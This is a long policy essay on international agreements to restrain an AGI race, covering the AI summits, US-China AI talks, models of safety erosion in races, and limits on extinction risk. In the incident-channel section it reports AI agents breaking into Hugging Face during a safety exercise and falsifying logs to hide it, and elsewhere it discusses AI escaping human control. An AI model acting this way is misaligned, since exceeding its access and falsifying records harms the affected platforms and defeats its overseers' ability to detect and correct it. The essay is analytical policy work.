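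An AGI agreement would be harder than either in one respect. In Barrett's model, the cost of acting stays at 10 however many other countries act. In a race, a developer gives up more by stopping as others stop, because the last one still working would have no competitors. A remaining CFC factory could win some customers and delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few years, but a remaining AGI project might gain lasting power over everyone else, or lose control of its system and make their restraint useless. Trade penalties and payments would have to be large enough to outweigh the chance of gaining that power, and inspectors could not use air samples to identify cheaters.

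The small number of racers is an advantage, though. Barrett notes that two countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can in theory sustain full cooperation, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. With three or more, the threat often fails, since the countries that have kept their promises may prefer renegotiating to carrying out a punishment that hurts them too. An agreement between the United States and China would come close to the two-country case. But the threat works only while both expect to keep dealing with each other, and a government that thought it was months from superintelligence might not expect that.

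## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

Governments have signed many documents about AI since 2019, but few are binding, and no agreement between the countries racing to build AGI provides for inspections. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. That is a modest result for the two countries whose agreement matters most, and they have not yet published most of the practical details.

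### From the OECD principles to the New Delhi summit

In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. They promised to promote AI that respects human rights, is secure and has somebody accountable for it. The principles have no legal force. A month later the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed a version of them. The principles' most lasting effect may be on vocabulary, since the EU and the Council of Europe later based their legal definitions of an AI system on the OECD's.

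Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. This was an achievement because the two main competitors in the AGI race publicly accepted that they shared the danger, though the declaration did not oblige them to do anything about it.

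The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more specific promise, but from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own level and judges whether a model has reached it. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on common thresholds. China did not sign, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds.

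About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and national security.

In February 2026, India hosted the first of these summits to be held in a developing country. This time 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. It covers access to AI, skills and shared research, and everything in it is voluntary. The summits have followed the pattern Barrett described for environmental treaties, in which wide membership is easiest to get when members have to do very little.

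A smaller group has done more technical work. Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests of models. Kenya is the only founding member from Africa, and China is not a member. The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025 and now describes its work as measurement and evaluation. Its members employ people who could one day staff an inspectorate, but in most cases the institutes can see a model before its release only if the company agrees.

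### A treaty that leaves out the laboratory

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

Parties to the treaty must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party sets up its own oversight and reports to the others, and the treaty doesn't create any inspectors or fines.

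The treaty also exempts national defence, national security activities, and most research on unreleased systems. Those exemptions make sense for a treaty about, say, automated decisions on welfare payments. But the most serious dangers of an AGI race could arise inside a company before it releases anything, or in a government project that counts as national security. Even full ratification would therefore leave most of the problem unaddressed.

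### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Each country backed the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue is open to every government but cannot set rules. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

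In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. That offer is attractive to governments that fear dependence on American firms. But the proposal set no limits on the most advanced developers, and countries that joined would run some risk of becoming dependent on Chinese technology instead.

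The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, both resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They differ most in how much control governments have over the text.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments elect a bureau of scientists, which picks authors from nominees | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, picks the writers; about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
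| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair, after comments from the advisers | The panel |
| Can it recommend policies? | No | No | No |
| How often it reports | Major assessments every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |

Line-by-line approval is slow and gives every government a chance to weaken a sentence, but a government that has approved the summary finds it hard to dispute the science later. The two AI bodies skip this approval to publish faster, which is probably the right choice in a field where a report can be out of date within months. However, this makes their findings easier to ignore, particularly for a government that voted against the panel.

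Like the AI panels, the Montreal Protocol's scientific panels could not set policy. But they reported to governments that had already agreed on limits they could tighten, which governments have not done for AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other complies, since neither would reveal its command systems. The agreement may hold anyway, because no leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. The greater danger, which the agreement did not address, is that software advises a leader who has only minutes to decide.

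Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 added little. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. In September, Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Xi then made a state visit to Washington.

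Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese text. Its seventh item, just above the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta, sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, which Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes, is almost the same except that it calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

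The difference in names matters little for now, because both governments plainly mean AI in general. It would matter in a treaty, because superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet. Read literally, a duty to report superintelligence incidents could cover no existing AI system.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The two sides then confirmed that the next dialogue would be on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have announced whether that meeting took place or what came of it.

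Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying, more narrowly, that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The narrower version would allow an autonomous system to take many smaller actions on its own. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel.

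*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement could mean an officer approving each target, or a general approving a month of operations in advance. An outside observer could not easily tell which had happened.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two presidents should have another chance to discuss the guardrails in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

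### What an incident channel would need

Neither the US nor China has said what counts as an AI incident, and it is unclear what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for sharing reports with each other, and probably some dedicated technical staff.

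The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why domestic reporting has to come before warnings between governments. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report of August 2026. During that week, the American government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents, however good its communication with Beijing was. California's law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is long compared with a three-day attack, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

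The threshold for notification would make a large difference. Triolo suggests notification whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch problems early but could produce a great many messages. Limiting notification to serious harm would produce fewer messages, but some would come too late.

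Each country also has reasons to keep quiet, because warning others means admitting a failure and may reveal what a secret model can do. But silence can be dangerous for the country responsible. If American AI agents got loose in a Chinese power grid, China might mistake the accident for an attack, and an early warning could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar argument in 1971, when they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications.

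A channel between governments doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI dialogue is currently part of the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. A separate office with technical staff would have a better chance of surviving such a dispute.

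### Calls for a slower pace

Warning systems do not slow AI development, and most calls for actual limits have come from outside governments. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. The campaign's examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human permission.

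A government can keep the first promise by giving an order to its armed forces. The second is harder to keep because a developer has to know in advance what its model will do, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers cannot always know this. With a month left, the closest thing to a red line is the Shenzhen understanding, which covers two countries and has no published text.

Employees of AI companies also called for slower development in a letter in July 2026. In a September essay, Amodei proposed evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and eventually cooperation between governments. Heads of leading companies rarely ask for this. But competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so even willing developers need governments to act.

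The United States has mostly resisted global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan also reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China, so his talk of joint guardrails would be a notable change if it leads to anything.

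A serious argument for the resistance is that if nobody can check whether China is keeping to a limit, an American government that obeys one may be giving up its lead for nothing. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that this can happen. The same argument is also a reason to develop verification, but Washington has shown little interest in an international body that could do it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

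### Penalties, money and votes

The EU has gone furthest towards enforcement. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. On Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. The Act gives 27 countries, none of them a leader in the race, some power over American companies that want European customers. It does much less to restrain a company that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use. The fine is also small compared with what a company might expect to gain from reaching AGI first.

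No AI agreement has a fund with assessed contributions like the ozone treaty's. The UN's plans to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries rely on voluntary contributions, which have proved unreliable in climate finance.

Countries outside the race have the most say in the UN bodies, which have the least power over developers. These countries have no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing. They may also lose the leverage from hosting data centres, since Trump said after Shenzhen that he would not let American companies build them abroad (KJZZ).

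The incident channel between the United States and China also leaves out other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, but the agreement would not entitle it to a warning. The convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a better model. It requires a country that has an accident to notify any other country the accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. An AI agreement could begin with the same duty, which the United States and China could accept without giving up their positions in the race.

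## What does "good enough" mean, and when would competitors settle for it?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to limit what anyone builds. Governments would need some idea of what a limit should achieve before they could negotiate one. They would also need an outcome that the competitors preferred to the uncertain result of a race.

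### Three standards

The most demanding standard is the best possible outcome. People have disagreed for thousands of years about what that would be, so rivals who insisted on it might not reach agreement before one of them built AGI.

A more modest standard is what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and harms nobody. Whether an agreement meets this standard depends on the starting point, because it could leave a country better off than a race would but worse off than it is today. The standard also protects whatever people already have. A company with a near-monopoly could object to any agreement that cut its profits, while a poor country that stayed just as poor would have no grounds for complaint.

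A good-enough outcome meets a stated minimum for every group. The minimum for China might include its independence, and the minimum for Kenya might include a low risk of catastrophe and a reliable income. Some groups could lose a little, as long as they stayed above their minimum.

The racers also have to prefer the agreement to racing. The atomic plans of 1946 failed to meet this participation condition. It depends on what a group would accept given the alternative, rather than on the group's minimum, which is what others owe it. A country with little power may accept much less than it is owed.

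### What changes, whatever your values

People with different values might still agree on some of the minimums. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) avoid choosing between moral theories. They ask how the unusual circumstances created by superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities were before. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. For example, a socialist and a libertarian give economic equality different weights today, but the new circumstances may push both weights in the same direction.

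They group the results under four headings.

| Heading | What would be unusual | What people should want more of |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous gains, a serious risk of extinction, and competition that could end in disaster | Safe but timely progress, order, and the ability to stop a catastrophe if ordinary cooperation fails |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, wealth and power may shift suddenly, and there is far more to share | A share for everyone, some guaranteed generosity, and continuity |
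| Population | People could copy digital minds cheaply, and some of those minds might suffer | Protection for digital minds, and planning of their numbers |
| Process | Events move very fast, and familiar rules may stop working | Wisdom, technical understanding, quick decisions and adaptable rules |

Allocation matters most for people outside the race. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk, so Bostrom and colleagues argue that she should, in fairness, get some of the benefit if things go well. They generalise this into a "risk compensation principle", under which governments should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm, for example because they would be dead. They add that governments should apply the principle carefully, because charging people for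 the risks they create without rewarding them for the benefits could discourage useful experiments.

As the world gets richer, helping everyone also takes a smaller share of its income. In 2017, 5% of the world's economic output would have given each person about $530. If the economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, the same 5% would give everyone $40,000 a year. An extremely rich country might be able to end poverty abroad with 0.1% of its income. Whether it gave 0.1% or 1% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything. Bostrom and colleagues call a guarantee of this kind "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny amount.

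Their other argument for sharing is that nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Extra money matters less the more a person has, so people who might win or lose should want insurance. Most people would also rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. This argument was more persuasive in 2018 than it is now. American and Chinese officials still don't know who will win, but they can rule out most other countries. As the race nears its end, the likely winner has less reason to insure against losing, which is another argument for reaching an agreement early.

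Consent could also lose its value later. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an AI so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal, and suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser. A government that negotiated after AGI without one might sign away far more than it realised.

The method is good at finding common ground, but it has a gap. A government using it might learn that it should care more about both safety and speed, but not how much of one to give up for the other. Requiring a way to stop catastrophes could even justify a single world authority, which is hard to reconcile with spreading power widely.

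### Keeping better futures within reach

A minimum that everyone accepts could also become permanent. In 1995, for example, countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to renegotiate the NPT when they agreed to extend it indefinitely. A government with superintelligence might enforce an agreement for centuries, so one that was merely tolerable when countries signed it could lock in a mediocre or unjust order.

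One reply is to count the ability to improve an agreement as part of the minimum. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that has not reached an ideal future but is well placed to get close to one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. People can recognise such a society before they have settled on an ideal, just as lost hikers can sensibly climb to where they can see the land around them before they decide where to go.

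MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a perfect society. He thinks utopianism has a terrible record, since past utopias often look horrifying to later generations. Another alternative is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. That approach is safer, but he doubts it could handle many enormous problems at once, or settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can become wiser first.

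His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. People would also need to keep many options open, reflect on their values, and hold debates in which better arguments tend to win.

MacAskill's bar is much higher than a bare minimum, because a society could be safe and well fed without being on track for anything near the best. He also wants the arrangements on his list to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but that stability would make a bad arrangement permanent too. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote for tightening limits suggests a partial solution. An AGI agreement could make it easier to raise a poor country's share than to cut it.

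Sharing power may help too. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers goals that many people value, but that each person would rather let others fund while spending on their own projects. If more people share power, they have more to gain by agreeing to fund these goals together. This works only if people still have some goals in common, which is not guaranteed.

Refusing a modest agreement also has a downside. The essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* distinguishes a future that one party imposes on everyone from one in which competition gradually destroys whatever doesn't help people compete. Countries that rejected every imperfect agreement to avoid being dominated might get relentless competition instead. It seems better to accept an imperfect agreement if people can improve it later.

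### Would abundance make victory less attractive?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks greater wealth could change what rivals want. In his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, cooperating would be a safer way to be better off than fighting over those resources.

Suppose two countries each have 50 units of wealth. After thousandfold growth, an equal split would give each of them 50,000, and total victory would give one of them 100,000. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, the equal split is worth about ten doublings and victory about eleven. If losing would leave a country with only its original 50, it should fight for everything only if it is more than 91% sure of winning.

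The argument is strong for wealth but weaker for power, because only one country can have the strongest army, however much they all grow. China might accept a smaller share of the world's income much more readily than permanent military inferiority, and so might the United States. In his 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict. He also says that the prospect of abundance changes incentives only if people understand it in advance. In an AGI race, leaders would therefore need to understand it before the race ended.

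### How a race wears down safety

Competition may lead even teams that want to be careful to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that are each trying to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a random capability *c*, from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. When *µ* is large, differences in capability matter more and skipping precautions helps less.

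The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s*, while losing to an equally careful team is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain from cutting corners is therefore *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting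 safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

*s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1*

With two fully hostile teams and *µ* = 1, safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety.

If everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*, to catch up. Winning that way would be worth *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gives up if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be.

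In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

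More rivals and more hostility usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information about where the teams stand. The race is always safest when the teams know nothing about their positions, because teams that discover they are close together have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

This would be awkward for anyone who wants countries to inspect each other, but the result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

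*1/(1 + e<sup>−md</sup>)*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and more than 99% when *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn from public information that they are far apart, but may abandon safety to win when they learn they are close. They find public information riskier than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. They also note that Albert Einstein, who had supported the atomic bomb because he feared a German one, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

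Epoch's public scores let Anthropic and OpenAI see how close they are to each other. If a few weeks' lead could decide who controls superintelligence, publishing the scores may encourage both companies to take fewer precautions. If luck matters more, publishing them should be less dangerous. Inspectors could report on precautions without revealing how capable a system is. In these models of the race, teams cannot make binding promises about safety, but Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that trusted each other could agree to be more careful than competition would otherwise allow.

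### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could try to stop a race by paying its rival to stay out. But the rival would fall further behind while it kept its promise, and once it was no longer a threat, the leader could stop paying.

Stafford and Trager examine a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. These keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain doesn't need a court to enforce it, and it can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

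When the rewards for being first are high, though, this kind of bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. This is plausibly because a country very close to the lead would not give up its good chance of winning, and one very far behind has little to threaten the leader with.

The United States might share medical AI and safety methods with China in return for a limit on systems that improve themselves. Nobody knows whether the current gap between the two countries is in the range where such a deal would work. Choosing what to share would also be hard. A discovery that makes AI better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing AI, so sharing the wrong technology could speed up development of the systems the deal is meant to limit.

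### A bargain with invented numbers

Suppose that two racers each value winning at 100, losing at 10 and a disaster at 0. They have an even chance of winning, and the race carries a 30% risk of disaster. Racing is then worth

*0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 38.5*

to each of them. A deal with a 5% risk of disaster would pay out 95% of the time. Each racer should therefore prefer the deal if its share is above 38.5/0.95, or about 40.5.

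Suppose a non-racing country has 8 today and would get 5 after a successful race. It expects 0.7 × 5, or 3.5, from the race, so it would do better under a deal that gave it more than 3.5/0.95, or about 3.7. But to expect at least as much as it has today, it would need 8/0.95, or about 8.4. A weak country might have to accept 4 because the alternative is worse. The deal would then satisfy the participation condition but leave the country with half of what it has today.

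If AGI is worth as much under a deal as after a successful race, the three parties have 115 (100 + 10 + 5) to divide. How much remains for the non-racing country depends heavily on how dangerous the racers think the race is.

| Risk of disaster in the race | Value of racing to each racer | Share each racer needs | Left for the non-racing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.3 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 52.1 | 10.8 |
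| 30% | 38.5 | 40.5 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

The non-racing country needs 8.4 to match what it has today, however dangerous the race is. If the racers put the risk below about 8%, no division gives that country 8.4 and both racers enough to stop. If they put it higher, such a division exists, and the room for negotiation grows as their estimate rises. Good evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as good diplomacy.

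Overconfidence can prevent a deal even when the race is very dangerous. If both racers think they have an 80% chance of winning, each values racing at 57.4 and wants at least 60.4 from a deal. Together they want more than the 115 available. They would have to believe the risk was about 38% before a deal could satisfy all three parties. Confidence on both sides also helped defeat the atomic talks of 1946.

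The example also shows that an outcome can be unacceptable even if all three parties agree to it. If the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, a deal with a risk of up to about 26% could still give each party the expected amount it requires. A good-enough outcome therefore needs a separate limit on risk.

### Should democracies try to win first?

Some people think the safest plan is for democracies to win and then offer everyone else good terms. Amodei set out a version of this plan in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to hardware. It would use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

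The plan is attractive for two reasons. If an authoritarian government won, people might never get the chance to remove it, while a coalition of elected governments would at least have to face voters. Also, in the race model with public information, a leader that is far enough ahead can take complete safety precautions without losing the race.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied that nobody could win such a race safely. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and he thinks an American push for the lead would almost certainly provoke a Chinese one. He calls the AGI race a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose if either built AGI.

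He proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals such as finding medicines or reducing road deaths. The United States and China would each adopt safety standards for their own protection, and neither would allow AGI until its developers could show that they could control it. But a sufficiently capable tool could help someone build a dangerous system, so the standards would have to restrict some tools too.

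The two sides disagree mainly about whether control will be ready in time. In the example, racing at a 90% risk of disaster is worth only 5.5, less than losing a safe race. Even then, a racer would gain by stopping alone only if that made its rival's project much safer. At a 30% risk, a racer would never gain by stopping alone, because racing is worth 38.5 and losing is worth at most 10. So even if Tegmark is right that the race is a terrible bet for everyone, ending it could still require an agreement. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is some evidence for his view of control, though a failure during a test doesn't prove that developers will fail to control AGI.

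Fear of losing to China makes racing less attractive, because a race can be lost. If an American official thinks that losing to China would be as bad as a disaster, the value of losing falls from 10 to 0, and the value of racing falls from 38.5 to 35. The official should then accept a slightly smaller share in a deal, provided that China would keep its side. The fear is also a good reason to demand strict verification, since being cheated would be worse too.

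America's lead over China is less useful than it looks. If Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, their race could take up the time that the lead was supposed to provide for safety. Democracies would have to coordinate their companies before they could use a lead to take precautions. Reaching AGI first would not end the danger either, because China could keep working on its own system. The winner would still need to inspect China's AI work, persuade China to stop, or use force.

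The promise of good terms after victory has the same weakness as the cash payments that Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids, because once the coalition had won, the losers could no longer threaten it and its supporters would have little left to withhold. Countries that the coalition now asks for help with chips or data centres would be wise to get their share in a binding agreement before they help.

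## How safe would AGI have to be for people who did not choose the risk?

Rivals might accept a deal that still carried a large risk of catastrophe, so people outside the race need a separate limit on that risk. Serious writers have defended limits as low as one in a billion a year and as high as 97%. They disagree about whose lives to count and how much longer people would live if AGI went well.

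### Limits for reactors, aircraft and the first atomic bomb

Regulators of dangerous machines usually set a numerical limit on risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. A nuclear reactor's chance of core damage must be below one in 10,000 each year, and aircraft must have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours. The aircraft figure is roughly what small private planes achieve. Airliner designers must show that a failure that would destroy the plane is expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

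If the world's roughly 400 reactors were all exactly at the American limit for core damage, one core would be damaged about every 25 years. Governments tolerate this because the building around a reactor usually keeps the radioactive material in, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Limits should be tighter for worse accidents, and the Asilomar biologists applied the same principle when they matched their containment to the expected danger.

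The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies this reasoning to extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he says that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage. Even if his extinction limit were a thousand times looser, at one in 100,000 a year, a 10% risk over the next decade would be about a thousand times higher than the limit.

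In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air react, releasing enough energy to set the atmosphere on fire. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later ruled it out in more detail. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of such a fire at slightly less than one in three million. This is the most famous limit on the risk of ending the world, but it may rest on a misunderstanding.

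Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all, as Horgan recounts in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Later writers disagree on the number. Nautilus gives three in a million, which is nine times higher, and Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000. Compton may never have set a limit, but Bethe could work out an answer from known physics, and other physicists could check it.

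Max Tegmark, one of Engels's co-authors, wants AI companies to do something similar. The paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark says companies should have to calculate it rigorously, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived *Guardian* report from May 2025. PC Gamer reports that his own estimate is 90%, and that he wants several companies to agree on a method, which would put political pressure on all of them. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay in favour of controllable AI tools, calls for both a number and a reason to believe it, though companies could easily publish only the number.

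Even a small risk matters a great deal when it applies to everyone. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today |
|---|---|
| One in a billion (Russell's stricter limit, for one year) | 8 |
| One in 100 million (his looser limit, for one year) | 83 |
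| One in three million (Buck's figure for Compton) | 2,800 |
| 1% | 83 million |
| 10% | 830 million |

The expected number of deaths doesn't account for whether anyone survives to rebuild, as people did after the war. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, so many people would consider a 1% chance of it worse than the certain loss of 83 million lives.

### The case for accepting a high risk

Russell has accused the AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Fortune, 2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

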